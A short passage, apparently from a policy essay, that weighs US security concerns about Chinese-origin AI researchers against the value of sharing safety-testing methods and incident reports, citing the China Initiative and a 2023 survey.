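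Some evidence comes from the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against economic espionage that began in 2018. The department ended it in 2022 after critics said it had cast suspicion on scientists of Chinese origin. Yu Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, surveyed 1,304 such scientists at American universities and found that 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers. People with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer, so the true share could be lower. But many of the leading AI researchers in the United States were born in China, and driving some of them away could harm the country more than the theft of a file would.

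The two positions conflict more over people and ideas than over model weights. A laboratory can secure its weights and limit who may copy them while still letting its staff discuss safety tests with Chinese researchers. Secrecy hindered the atomic talks of 1947. Officials could avoid repeating this by deciding early which testing methods and incident reports they are willing to share, while most of that material is still privately held and unclassified.
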